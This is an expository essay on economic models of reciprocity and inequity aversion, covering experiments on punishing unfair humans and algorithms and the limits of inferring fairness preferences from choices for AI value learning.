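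A responder's choice can also depend on what she thinks the proposer expected her to do. Suppose a responder with Y = 0.12 is offered 8/2 in the mini-ultimatum game where the proposer could have offered 5/5. If she thinks he expected her to accept, then in her view he meant her to have 2 when she could have had 5. The midpoint is 3.5, so his kindness is −1.5. Accepting gives her 2 but also gives 8 to an unkind proposer, which lowers her utility by 0.12 × 1.5 × 8 = 1.44, so she accepts. If she thinks he expected her to refuse, then in her view he meant her to have nothing. The midpoint is then 2.5 and his kindness is −2.5. Accepting would now lower her utility by 0.12 × 2.5 × 8 = 2.40, which is more than the 2 she would gain, so she refuses.

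A selfish proposer who expects the responder to accept an 8/2 split offers it, and she accepts. If he expects her to refuse it, he offers 5/5. Either expectation can be self-confirming, so the same two people could end up with an unequal split or an equal one.

Testing a theory like this properly requires asking people what they believe. *Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games* reports an experiment that did so, with a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a mini-ultimatum game. About 80% of first movers did what was best for them materially, what was best according to the theory, or both. This standard is fairly lenient because it also counts selfish choices. The remaining first movers were almost always kinder than the theory allows.

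### Equal shares as the neutral point

All of these models need a neutral point, where an action is neither kind nor unkind. The midpoint of the responder's possible payoffs is easy to calculate, but it predicts the wrong order of refusal rates in the mini-ultimatum games. If the proposer expects the responder to accept, the midpoint is 3.5 when the alternative to offering 2 is 5/5, and 5 when it is 2/8. The offer of 2 falls short by 1.5 in the first game and by 3 in the second, so responders should refuse more often in the second, but they refused less often. When the alternative is 10/0, the midpoint is 1 and an offer of 2 counts as a favour, yet 9% of responders refused it.

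Rabin described his measure of kindness as deliberately simplistic and showed that his general results hold for many other measures. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018), in *Modelling Kindness*, compared his definition with their own and gave several reasons for preferring theirs. They also revised their definition slightly to remove a flaw that Isoni and Sugden had found.

Falk and Fischbacher used equal payoffs as the neutral point between kind and unkind. In their questionnaire, when the other person could choose any division, the average kindness rating was −23.2 for receiving 4 out of 10 and +29.4 for receiving 5. Respondents therefore saw an equal split as mildly kind, so the neutral offer was probably a little under half.

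Their model combines outcomes with intentions. The outcome term is the responder's payoff minus the proposer's, so it is negative when she is behind. They multiply it by an intention factor, which is 1 if he could reasonably have treated her better. If he couldn't, the factor is ε, a number between 0 and 1 that varies from person to person. Someone with ε = 0 cares only about intended inequality, while someone with ε = 1 reacts to inequality in the same way whatever its cause. For a responder who moves once, utility is

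U = own payoff + ρ × intention factor × outcome term × change she makes to his payoff,

where ρ measures her concern for reciprocity. If she is behind, the outcome term is negative, so she gains utility by reducing his payoff.

The definition of "reasonable" comes from the questionnaire. Students considered 8/2 less unkind when the only alternative was 2/8, presumably because they didn't expect anyone to volunteer for the smaller share. They did not discount kindness in the same way, rating an offer of 2/8 at about +62 whether the other person could have chosen any division or the only alternative was 8/2.

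With the total scaled to 1, the model implies that responders accept 8/2 with probability 5/(12ρ) if the alternative was 5/5, and with probability 5/(12ερ) if it was 2/8. Setting both ρ and ε to 0.75 gives refusal rates of 44% and 26%, almost exactly what Falk and colleagues observed, but two adjustable parameters can easily match two numbers. The same values also imply 26% for the other two games, where the observed rates were 18% and 9%, so the model captures the main contrast between the 5/5 game and the other three but misses the differences among those three.

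Falk and Fischbacher's model also treats the proposer's expectations in the opposite way to Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory, an offer of 8/2 is less kind if the proposer expected the responder to refuse it, because he meant her to get nothing. In Falk and Fischbacher's, it is less kind if he expected her to accept, because he expected to come out ahead. This gives their model a unique equilibrium in the ultimatum game. The more he expects her to accept, the more attractive refusing becomes, so her probability of accepting settles between 0 and 1.

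### Types instead of intentions

David Levine proposed a simpler model in 1998, in which people respond to what sort of person they are dealing with. Everyone has an altruism coefficient a between −1 and 1, which is negative for spiteful people. Each person maximises

own payoff + k × other's payoff, where k = (own a + λ × other's a)/(1 + λ).

Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the other person's character matters. If λ is zero, k is a fixed attitude towards everyone. If λ is positive, people are nicer to altruists and nastier to spiteful people.

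A responder refuses an offer of 2 out of 10 when k is below −1/4. With λ = 0.5, a responder whose own a is zero has k = 0 towards a selfish proposer and accepts. She refuses the same offer from a very spiteful proposer with a = −0.9, because k is then −0.3. A responder who is rather spiteful herself, with a = −0.4, refuses the selfish proposer's offer too. The model can therefore explain why people so often refuse low offers only if there is a fair amount of spite in the population.

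In this model, alternatives matter because they affect what the responder can infer about the proposer from his offer. A proposer who passes over an equal split is probably not very altruistic. Passing over 2/8 is much weaker evidence of this, since even fairly generous people would do so. If he had no alternative, the responder learns nothing about him, and if he could have taken everything, his offer is evidence in his favour. The model therefore predicts the observed order of refusals without any beliefs about beliefs. Levine did not need psychological games, because ordinary game theory already deals with players who are unsure of each other's characteristics, as in poker.

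The approaches differ over someone who is known to be generous but has had no chance to help. Levine's players would treat him well, while Rabin's would be indifferent to him. An experiment on advice is easier to explain in terms of character. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) reports that people punished selfish decision-makers more harshly when they had been advised to be prosocial, and more leniently when they had been advised to be selfish, than when they had received no advice. Advice changes neither the payoffs nor the alternatives, so it does not change Falk and Fischbacher's intention factor. But someone who behaves selfishly after being advised to be prosocial looks like a more selfish person.

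### Proposers without intentions

If people retaliate against bad intentions, they should retaliate less against something that has none. Most of the older evidence supports this. In Sally Blount's 1995 study, the lowest offer people would accept out of $10 averaged $2.91 from a person and $1.20 from a random device. Falk and Fischbacher describe similar results in other games. In their own experiment with Ernst Fehr, second movers rewarded and punished significantly less when chance had determined the first mover's action. Gary Charness found that workers' effort depended less on their wage when an employer hadn't chosen it. Some people still reacted to chance outcomes, which is why Falk and Fischbacher included ε in their model. Computers seemed similar to chance. In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues found that people rejected unfair offers from a computer less often than the same offers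 from a person.

More recent experiments have had different results. *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026, *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*) found that people see machines as capable of wrongdoing and punish them for it. According to Dolan's *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (2026), the more than 6,000 participants got just as angry at unfair algorithms as at unfair humans and retaliated just as often, even at a cost to themselves. An earlier study, covered in PsyPost's *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives* (2023), also found that people in an artificial society of humans and bots share money with bots and punish them.

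Other research still finds that people react less strongly to discrimination by algorithms than by humans. *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination* (Xu, Yu and Peng, 2022) traces the weaker desire to punish algorithms to a belief that they lack free will. The desire was stronger when the algorithm seemed more human, and among people who tend to see human qualities in nonhuman things. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people felt less outrage when an AI rather than a human denied loans to minority applicants. Explaining that the system had learned its bias from historical data reduced their outrage further.

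These results may be compatible, because participants were in different positions. In the discrimination research, people judged a wrong done to others. In Eng and Yam's experiments with unfair offers, participants could lose money themselves, which may have made them angrier. Blount's experiment is also only loosely comparable. Her random device made an offer on behalf of another person, so refusing it took money from someone who had done nothing wrong. When an algorithm makes an offer and keeps the rest, refusing takes money only from the algorithm that made the offer.

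The new results probably don't refute the idea that people respond to intentions. In all of these models except Levine's, people respond to the intention they perceive, whether or not it exists. A random device doesn't select one offer over another for a reason, but an algorithm can appear to. Psychologists distinguish between agency, the ability to plan and act intentionally, and experience, the capacity to feel. If people think machines have agency but little experience, they would consider machines guilty but find punishing them unsatisfying. In their first study, Eng and Yam found that people were less satisfied after punishing machines, although later studies replicated this only in part. Dolan reports that people felt more strongly that justice had been done if the machine sounded hurt or promised fairer offers. Xu and colleagues' findings on free will and human likeness are also consistent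 with this explanation.

The theory would be circular if every punished machine counted as one to which people ascribe intentions, because no result could then contradict it. Researchers need to measure what people think of the machine separately from whether they punish it, as Xu and colleagues did with free will. Participants may also have had the programmers or the company in mind, or have refused because they dislike unequal outcomes whatever the cause. That dislike would lead people to punish humans and machines equally without ascribing intentions to either.

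In nine experiments, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, in *Algorithm exploitation*, found that people expected AI partners to be as cooperative as humans but were less willing to return their cooperation. In Falk and Fischbacher's formula, a person's response depends on how much it changes the other's payoff, so people should both reward and punish a machine if they think its payoff counts, and have no reason to do either if they think it doesn't. People punished machines as readily as humans but repaid them less, which suggests that reward and punishment don't depend on the same view of the other party, though different research teams measured them in different games.

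Repeating the mini-ultimatum experiment with an algorithm as the proposer would be a more direct test. If people ascribe intentions to the algorithm, they should reject an 8/2 offer often when the alternative was 5/5 and rarely when it was 10/0, as they do with human proposers. If they only dislike getting less, they should reject 8/2 equally often whatever the alternative was.

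## How well the models predict what people do

Theorists wrote most of these utility functions to explain experiments they already knew about. A harder test is to estimate a function from some of a person's choices and then use it to predict that person's other choices, preferably in a different game.

### Fit, new data and flexibility

The simplest measure is fit, the share of choices a model gets right or the share of the variation it explains. Fit favours flexible models, because a function with enough adjustable parameters can match both the random noise in the data and the real patterns. Researchers guard against this with out-of-sample prediction, estimating a model on one part of the data and testing it on the rest.

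Predicting behaviour in a different setting is harder. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, calls this portability and describes a test of it with models of risk. Machine-learning algorithms predicted how people value lotteries better than economists' models did when the training and test data came from the same setting, but worse when the test data came from a new one. An AI system must also predict across settings if it has watched someone split restaurant bills and has to predict how she will divide an inheritance.

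No model can predict perfectly if people who face the same choice twice choose differently. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues therefore proposed measuring completeness, the share of the predictable variation that a model captures:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error).

If the naive guess is off by 10 on average, the model by 7 and the best possible rule by 4, the model is 50% complete. A low score means that some other function of the same information would predict better. If the score is close to 100%, much better predictions require new information, such as what the person believes about the other player. Liang reports that economists' models are nearly complete for average cooperation rates in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but that a well-known model of learning was only about 30% complete in another repeated game.

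A model may also do well only because it rules out few outcomes. Selten and Krischker's measure of predictive success corrects for this by subtracting the share of possible outcomes that a model allows from the share of observations that it gets right. A model that allows half of all outcomes and gets half of the observations right scores zero, because a random half of the outcomes would do as well on average.

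### Three types of student

*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) estimates people's distributional preferences and reciprocity from their choices, then uses the estimates to predict what the same people would do in other games. In 2010, 174 students in Zurich attended two sessions three months apart. In each session they made 117 choices between two divisions of money. Fourteen students reversed themselves so often that the researchers could not estimate their preferences, which left 160.

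In 39 of the choices, the student acted as a dictator and picked one of two divisions. These choices varied in who was ahead and in how much it cost to change the other person's payoff. The other 78 choices used the same pairs of divisions, but the student had to say which he would pick if the other person had given up a third division to let him choose.

In half of these cases, giving up the third division was kind. For example, the other person could have taken 530 points and left the student 550. She instead let him choose between 1,050 for himself and 270 for her, or 690 for himself and 390 for her, so he gained and she lost whichever he picked. In the other half, her decision made him worse off for certain and gave her a chance of getting more. The experiment measured a student's reciprocity by how his choice between the same two divisions changed when the other person had given up a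 third.

Bruhin and colleagues used the weighted utility function with softmax errors, but let the weight w on the other person's payoff depend on four parameters: its value when the student was behind, its value when he was ahead, an adjustment if the other person had been kind, and another if she had been unkind. Someone with weight w loses 1 − w in utility for each dollar he gives up and gains w for each dollar the other person receives, so he will pay up to w/(1 − w) dollars to give her one dollar.

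In the first session, the students as a group put a weight of 0.08 on the other person's payoff when behind and 0.26 when ahead. A student with a weight of 0.25 would pay up to 33 cents to give the other person a dollar. After kind treatment, the weight when ahead rose to about 0.33, or 50 cents. After unkind treatment, it fell only from 0.26 to about 0.22, or 28 cents. On these estimates, the average student would still pay to help someone who had just treated him badly.

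The averages don't account for people who pay to make others poorer, yet up to 20% of students did so at some prices. To describe such minorities, the researchers fitted a finite mixture model, which assumes that the population consists of a few types. It simultaneously estimates each type's parameters, its share of the population and each person's probability of belonging to it. The researchers did not have to specify in advance that one type would be selfish or vengeful. With three types, almost every student clearly belonged to one of them. The two-type model did not capture the minority who made others poorer, and in the four-type model the types changed between sessions.

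These are the estimates from the first session.

| Type | Share | Weight when behind | Weight when ahead | Change after kindness | Change after unkindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40% | 0.16 | 0.46 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47% | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Behindness averse | 12% | −0.44 | −0.15 (unclear) | +0.17 (unclear) | −0.08 (unclear) |

"Unclear" marks estimates that could easily be zero. In the second session the shares were 36%, 54% and 10%.

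A strongly altruistic student would pay 86 cents to give the other person a dollar when ahead and 19 cents when behind. After kind treatment, the student would pay $1.59 when ahead and 45 cents when behind. A moderately altruistic student would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind, and kind treatment didn't change those amounts.

Behindness-averse students would pay to take money away from someone who had more. Bruhin and colleagues put the amount at 78 cents per dollar, but this seems to be a slip. With w = −0.437, the formula w/(1 − w) gives 30 cents (0.437/1.437), while ignoring the minus sign gives 78 cents (0.437/0.563). The experiment also could not have detected a willingness to pay 78 cents, because the lowest weight it could measure was −3, which corresponds to 75 cents.

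The two altruistic types, who made up almost 90% of the sample, generally responded more to whether they were ahead or behind than to how the other person had behaved. Behindness-averse students showed no reliable reciprocity.

None of the three types was selfish, although several earlier studies had classified 44% to 54% of participants as selfish. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that many of those participants were moderate altruists who had too few chances to help others cheaply. The researchers' simulations suggest that their method would have found a selfish type if one existed.

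Fehr and Schmidt's model assumes that people dislike being ahead as well as being behind, but no type among the Zurich students disliked both. This may be peculiar to students, since Kerschbamer and Müller found that roughly two thirds of a German internet panel of 3,500 people did. The Zurich students were also never offered an equal split, which can change people's choices a great deal. In an ultimatum experiment by Güth, Huck and Müller, 71% of proposers chose to divide 20 equally rather than keep 17. When the fairer option was instead to keep 9 and give 11, only 33% chose it.

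Over the three months, 76% of students stayed in the same type, although only nine of the 19 behindness-averse students did. Positive reciprocity was the least stable parameter, falling from 0.07 to 0.03 for the whole sample.

### Carrying the estimates into new games

At the end of the second session, the students also played ten trust games and two games in which they could reward or punish. In the trust games, both players got 600 points if the first mover did not trust the second. If she did, he could keep 1,200 and leave her nothing, or pay a cost to give her 900. The cost ranged from zero to 900 points.

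Bruhin and colleagues used the second-session estimates to predict each student's behaviour, and measured how much of the variation the predictions explained.

| Information used | Trust games | Reward and punishment games |
|---|---|---|
| Personal characteristics | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Characteristics and predictions from the three types | 34.9% | 26.7% |
| Characteristics and predictions from individual estimates | 34.3% | 25.1% |
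| Characteristics and both sets of predictions | 37.4% | 30.2% |

The personal characteristics were personality, cognitive ability, age, gender, income and field of study. The three types require 12 preference parameters, compared with 640 for separate estimates of 160 people. The individual estimates did no better on their own, probably because they fitted much of the noise in each student's choices. For value learning, this suggests that identifying which of a few types someone belongs to may be almost as useful as modeling them in detail, although the researchers had 117 choices from each student to identify the type.

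These figures probably make the preference estimates look more predictive than they are. The predictions from preferences took into account the cost of repaying trust, but the regression on personal characteristics did not. Almost any model would predict that people repay less when it costs more, so the regression would have explained more than 5.9% if it had included the cost. The predictions were also too extreme. As the predicted probability of repaying rose from 0 to 100%, actual repayment rose by only 61 percentage points. Although the games were new, the students played them in the same session as the choices used to estimate their preferences.

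The estimates ranked the altruistic types correctly. Strongly altruistic students repaid trust far more often than moderately altruistic ones and spent more on rewards. But the estimates failed badly for the behindness averse students, who put a slightly negative weight on the other person's payoff when ahead, even after kind treatment. The model predicted that these students would repay trust only by mistake, even when it cost them nothing. They often repaid it at low and medium costs, about as often as the moderately altruistic students did.

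Bruhin and colleagues suggest that trusting someone is unmistakably kind, more so than giving up one of three abstract divisions of points. If so, the function lacks an input for how kind the other person seemed, since it includes only whether she was kind.

### Beliefs and mistakes in the prisoner's dilemma

Another missing input is what people expect of each other. In Miettinen and colleagues' sequential prisoner's dilemma experiment, each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 5. Each of the 96 students chose a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection, so there were eight possible plans. The students also estimated how often others would cooperate in reply to each first move, and earned more for accurate estimates.

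The researchers compared six models. Besides selfishness, they tested altruism with a fixed weight, Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion, and a version of Charness and Rabin's function that they call conditional welfare. Their reciprocity model adds a parameter that lowers the weight on the other's payoff after a defection. The sixth, *Homo moralis*, describes someone who partly asks what would happen if everyone did the same. He maximises

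(1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × the payoff he would get if the other player followed his strategy too,

where κ is between 0 and 1.

Miettinen and colleagues fitted each model separately to each group of students who had chosen the same plan, using each student's stated beliefs. The reciprocity model and *Homo moralis* each fitted about 83% of the students, conditional welfare 82%, inequity aversion 60%, altruism 44% and selfishness 28%. In eight comparisons that grouped the students or penalised flexibility differently, conditional welfare and reciprocity were among the best models, though *Homo moralis* or inequity aversion did better in some.

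Beliefs strongly affected these results. Of the conditional cooperators, who replied to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection, 92% also cooperated as first movers, compared with 29% of the unconditional defectors, who always defected in reply. If everyone had correct beliefs, inequity-averse players would be less willing than selfish players to cooperate first, because they would particularly mind being exploited. But the conditional cooperators expected 67% of others to return cooperation, while the unconditional defectors expected only 35%, and the true figure was 47%. People tended to assume that others were like themselves, and were also somewhat too optimistic about outcomes that would benefit them.

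Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, reanalysed the same choices with a stricter penalty for flexibility. He treats a model as a code for describing data. If all eight plans are equally likely, recording one student's plan takes three yes-or-no answers, or three bits. A model that correctly identifies the common plans makes it possible to record them in fewer bits. Cueva also adds a penalty for the range of plans that each model could have fitted, whether or not anybody chose them. A model compresses the data only if it shortens the descriptions by more than this penalty.

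He left out the reciprocity model, which his analysis could not distinguish from conditional welfare. He also assumed that everyone's beliefs matched the actual rates of cooperation. He tested each model in an exact version, which treats all plans it does not predict as equally serious misses, and in one with softmax errors.

| Model | Free parameters | Plans allowed, out of 8 | Students fitted | Compression, exact version | Compression with random error |
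|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo moralis* | 1 | 3 | 55% | −6.7% | +10.7% |
| Conditional welfare | 2 | 4 | 56% | −16.1% | +0.2% |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 3 | 50% | −11.9% | −4.0% |
| Selfishness | 0 | 1 | 14% | −16.7% | −5.5% |
| Altruism | 1 | 3 | 22% | −40.1% | −24.4% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's flexibility. *Homo moralis* has one parameter and inequity aversion has two, but both allow three of the eight plans. Whether a model counts as successful also depends on the score used. The exact version of *Homo moralis* succeeds by Selten and Krischker's measure, because it fits 55% of students while allowing 37.5% of plans, but by Cueva's measure it does worse than assuming that all eight plans are equally common.

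Only two models compressed the data, and only when they allowed for random error. The 32 students who defected at every point show why allowing for error matters. A selfish first mover with correct beliefs about second movers should cooperate, because enough of them return cooperation to make it profitable. But cooperating earns him on average less than half a point more than defecting, worth under 15 centimes. Under the exact selfish model, all 32 students are complete prediction failures. Under the version with errors, their first move is an easy mistake to make because they lose so little by it.

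The best model, *Homo moralis* with random error, needs about 2.68 bits per student instead of three. Knowing exactly how common each plan was would lower this to about 2.29. The model therefore achieved about 45% of the possible reduction, which is Cueva's equivalent of completeness. Conditional welfare achieved less than 1%.

The hit rates also show how much beliefs contribute. *Homo moralis* fitted 83% of students with each student's own beliefs and 55% when Cueva assumed everyone held the same beliefs. The data come from one game and 96 students, so the order of the models could easily change in another sample. The benefit of knowing people's beliefs seems more likely to recur, because every model in the table fitted more students when it used their own beliefs.

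### The same person in different games

A model can predict how many people will do something without predicting which people. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, tested this with 72 students, of whom 61 made choices consistent enough to analyse. Each student played four games, once each. The researchers estimated envy (α) from the lowest ultimatum offer a student would accept, and guilt (β) from how much of £20 the student would give up as a dictator to make both payoffs equal. They then used these values to predict the student's behaviour in other roles and games.

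Fehr and Schmidt's model implies that anyone whose guilt parameter, β, is below 0.3 should contribute nothing in the public-goods game. The model came closer on the total than on individual choices. Twenty students had a β below 0.3 and 17 students contributed nothing, but only seven students were in both groups. The other 13 students with low β contributed, while ten students with higher β did not.

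The model also came close to the total number of equal offers in the ultimatum game, but did not reliably predict which students made them. It predicts that students with a guilt parameter (β) above 0.5 will offer half, regardless of what they expect the responder to do. There were 33 such students, and 29 students in the whole sample offered half. But only 18 of the 33 (55%) did so, compared with 42% of students with lower β, a difference that could not be distinguished from chance.

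Blanco and colleagues conclude that inequity aversion predicts behavior better for groups than for individuals. They suggest that it captures different motives in different games, and that a person with one of these motives may not have the others. This is consistent with the experiments by Baader and colleagues, in which most second movers changed strategy at least once across eight similar games.

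The results may be compatible with the Zurich findings. Both differences above were in the predicted direction, and a sample of 61 could easily miss a moderate relationship. Blanco and colleagues also estimated each parameter from a single switching point, whereas Bruhin and colleagues had 117 choices per person. Even with all those choices, preferences and personal characteristics together left more than 60% of the variation in the new games unexplained. A system that has seen someone play one game should therefore make only tentative predictions about what she will do in the next.

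There is less evidence about whether laboratory estimates carry over to ordinary life. Bruhin and colleagues cite studies in which trust, charitable giving and contributions to public goods in the laboratory were correlated with similar behaviour outside it. They point out that most of these studies do not estimate a utility function, which precise predictions would require. The correlations suggest that people who are generous in the laboratory tend to be generous elsewhere, but do not establish that a student with a weight of 0.25 would pay 33 cents to give a colleague or neighbour a dollar.

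### Predicting retaliation

The Zurich estimates don't support the view, held by many economists, that negative reciprocity is stronger than positive reciprocity. Across the whole sample, unkindness changed the weight by 0.04 in both sessions, while kindness changed it by 0.07 in the first and 0.03 in the second. Bruhin and colleagues cite a field experiment by DellaVigna and colleagues on workers' preferences towards their employers, which also did not find negative reciprocity to be substantially stronger.

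But the unkind acts in Zurich were rather mild. When students rated a sample of them from 1 (very unkind) to 5 (very kind), the average ratings lay between 2.1 and 2.8, not far below the midpoint of 3. The kind acts scored between 3.8 and 4.8. The mildness of the unkind acts may partly explain why unkindness had a small effect.

The provocation was clearer in the reward and punishment games. In one, the other person could choose 600 points each, or 900 for herself and 300 for the student. The student could then spend up to 30 points, each of which raised or lowered her payoff by 10. At that rate, punishing is worthwhile only if w is below −0.11.

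After an unkind choice, the estimated weight for someone who was behind was 0.04 for moderately altruistic students and 0.11 for strongly altruistic ones. These weights predict that neither type would punish the unkind person, and that strongly altruistic students would pay to make her richer. Yet on average both types punished her. Unkindness would have to lower a moderately altruistic student's weight by 0.17 for him to punish, about nine times the drop estimated from the earlier choices.

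The model made the opposite mistake about behindness-averse students. It implied that they would punish whether or not the other person had been kind, but they punished to a significant degree only after an unkind choice. The students who had seemed most purely concerned with their relative payoff were also responding to how the other person had treated them.

The prisoner's dilemma can't show how strong this motive is. When Miettinen and colleagues added the reciprocity parameter to conditional welfare, they could explain the choices of only one more student out of 96. But a second mover who defects after a defection gets 10 points instead of 5, so retaliating also earns more. Since no one in the game could give up money to punish, it couldn't show how many students would have done so.

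Negative reciprocity therefore seems to depend heavily on the situation, and a single number estimated from mild cases predicts it poorly. To predict whether someone will retaliate, an observer would need to know what else the other person could have done and how unkind her choice seemed to the person it affected. Bruhin and colleagues recommend measuring these perceptions directly and including them in the model.

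Averages are particularly misleading here, because a minority who punish can change how everyone else behaves. A selfish proposer, for example, may offer half for fear of a refusal. The average Zurich student's weight when behind and badly treated was about 0.04, which implies that nobody would refuse an offer of 2 out of 10 except by mistake. Yet 44% of responders refused that offer in Falk and colleagues' game when the proposer could have offered 5/5 instead.

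## Whether behaviour can reveal which fairness motive is at work

The argument for having an AI system learn fairness from human choices has four premises.

1. People's choices reflect their preferences.
2. The learner knows how people make mistakes.
3. The utility functions it considers include the true one.
4. The choices it observes would have been different if another of those functions were true.

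If all these premises hold, the learner should eventually be able to identify the true function. But each premise can fail when the preferences concern fairness, and the learner may still predict well when one does.

### Five explanations of one refusal

The woman who refuses 2 dollars out of 10 may be envious, which the Fehr–Schmidt function would represent with any α above 1/3. She may be angry at a proposer who could have offered more. She may care only about money and want a reputation for toughness. Refusing costs her 2 dollars, but she recovers them in the next round if the same proposer then offers 4 instead of 2. She may be following a norm that people should turn down insulting offers. Or she may have made a mistake. Under the softmax rule, a selfish responder refuses 2 dollars 12% of the time if the noise λ is 1, and 27% of the time if it is 2.

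These explanations make different predictions about other situations.

| Explanation | The proposer had no alternative | One anonymous round | A stranger gains by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | refuses | refuses | minds |
| Anger at intent | accepts | refuses | doesn't mind |
| Reputation | probably accepts | accepts | doesn't mind |
| Norm | depends on the norm | depends on the norm | depends on the norm |
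| Mistake | sometimes refuses | sometimes refuses | doesn't mind |

Envy and anger at intent explain the woman's refusal equally well, but they could lead her AI assistant to act differently. Suppose the assistant attributes the refusal to envy and gives her an α of about 1/3, the lowest value that fits. She and a colleague have $10 each, and he is about to receive $6 more by luck. The assistant calculates that his windfall would lower her utility from 10 to 8. It would therefore block the windfall, spending up to $1.50 of her money if necessary. If it had attributed the refusal to anger at intent, it would leave the windfall alone, because nobody had been unkind to her.

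This wouldn't matter to a program that only had to play the ultimatum game as she does. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) distinguishes using inverse reinforcement learning to imitate someone from using it to represent her preferences. Only the second use requires a reward function that matches what she wants.

The premise that choices reflect preferences is harder to apply when people are building a reputation or following a norm. A woman who refuses an unfair offer for the sake of her reputation is acting on a preference for money, and also on what she expects to happen next. Someone following a norm may privately wish the norm didn't exist.

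### Separating preferences from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) present a theorem that challenges the premise that the learner knows how people err. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality, biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

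Suppose the observer already knows what the woman would do in every possible situation. Many pairs of reward function and planner would still fit her behaviour. She may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does, so that refusing 2 dollars is its own reward. She may want nothing, and have a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function. Or she may be perfectly irrational and always do what she least wants. For any reward function, some planner turns it into the behaviour the observer saw.

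An AI that acted on a guess could therefore do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about regret, which is how far a course of action falls short of the best one available. Whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function.

Scientists often deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, and they find that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the woman's behaviour. The three odd pairs contain little more than that, because a few extra lines of code turn a description of her behaviour into any of them. A sensible pair must also specify which of her choices were mistakes and how large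 they were, so its program is probably longer. Simplicity also can't settle the direction of her preferences, because reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible pair gives another pair that fits and is about equally simple.

They prove that the odd pairs are close to the simplest possible, provided the programming language is reasonable. They only argue that the sensible pair is more complex. Their evidence is that people's judgements of rationality are detailed and vary considerably. For example, Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which answers to a well-known puzzle about risk are rational.

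Armstrong and Mindermann reply to their own theorem that modest assumptions may be enough to make inference possible again. People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which wants are likely.

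In an economic game, such assumptions can be ordinary. If people usually want more money when nobody else is affected, and usually manage to choose it, we can rule out that the woman wants nothing or wants the opposite of what she chooses. If her reward depends on payoffs, she doesn't value refusing for its own sake, although this assumption would also exclude someone who follows a norm of refusing. The softmax rule adds the assumption that people make a mistake less often the more reward it loses them.

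The theorem is therefore a weaker objection to learning fairness than it may seem, because nobody proposes to learn it without such assumptions. But somebody has to choose them, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of a person can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. The assumptions above also don't help distinguish envy from anger, since a rational person could feel either.

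### Generosity or confusion in public-goods games

Economists have long had a dispute of this kind about public-goods games. A selfish player who understands the game contributes nothing, which is the least the rules allow, so any mistake such a player makes will look like generosity.

Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West argued that much of the cooperation in these games comes from confusion. One way to test this is to have people play with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with changes, including a quiz that participants had to answer correctly before proceeding. They classified only 2.5% of participants in one study and 4% in another as misunderstanding the game, and concluded that confusion could not explain cooperation.

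Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, called this misleading. In the second study, 74% of participants passed the quiz but still answered Burton-Chellew and colleagues' comprehension question incorrectly. Wang and colleagues also found an increasing pattern of contributions when the partners were computers, which is hard to explain as concern for others.

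*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024), by contrast, gives evidence that its participants understood the task. Only 2.8% reported not fully understanding it, and excluding them did not change the results. Contributions were also spread unevenly over the possible amounts, whereas random choices would have been spread evenly. This evidence is fairly weak, because people who misunderstand a game may believe that they understand it, and a misunderstanding that many of them share would not look random. The main finding, that contributions did not rise when each one did more good, is also hard to reconcile with simple altruism. Someone who puts a fixed positive weight on others' payoffs should be more willing to contribute in that case.

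The dispute extends to why contributions fall when people play repeatedly. Players may be conditional cooperators who stop giving when others give little, or confused players who gradually learn that giving loses them money. Most experiments can't separate these explanations, because players see both what their groupmates did and what they themselves earned. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 Swiss participants and found that learning mattered more than conditional cooperation.

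Some cooperation in these games is probably real and some is probably confusion, but nobody has settled the proportions. A forecaster doesn't need to know them, since both explanations predict that contributions start fairly high and then fall. But an assistant that mistook a confused player's early contributions for generosity would give away money she wanted to keep.

### Inferring another person's dislike of inequality

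People can infer each other's fairness preferences from a few choices, at least when they have a simple function to use. Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in two online experiments, each with 200 Americans, reported in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*.

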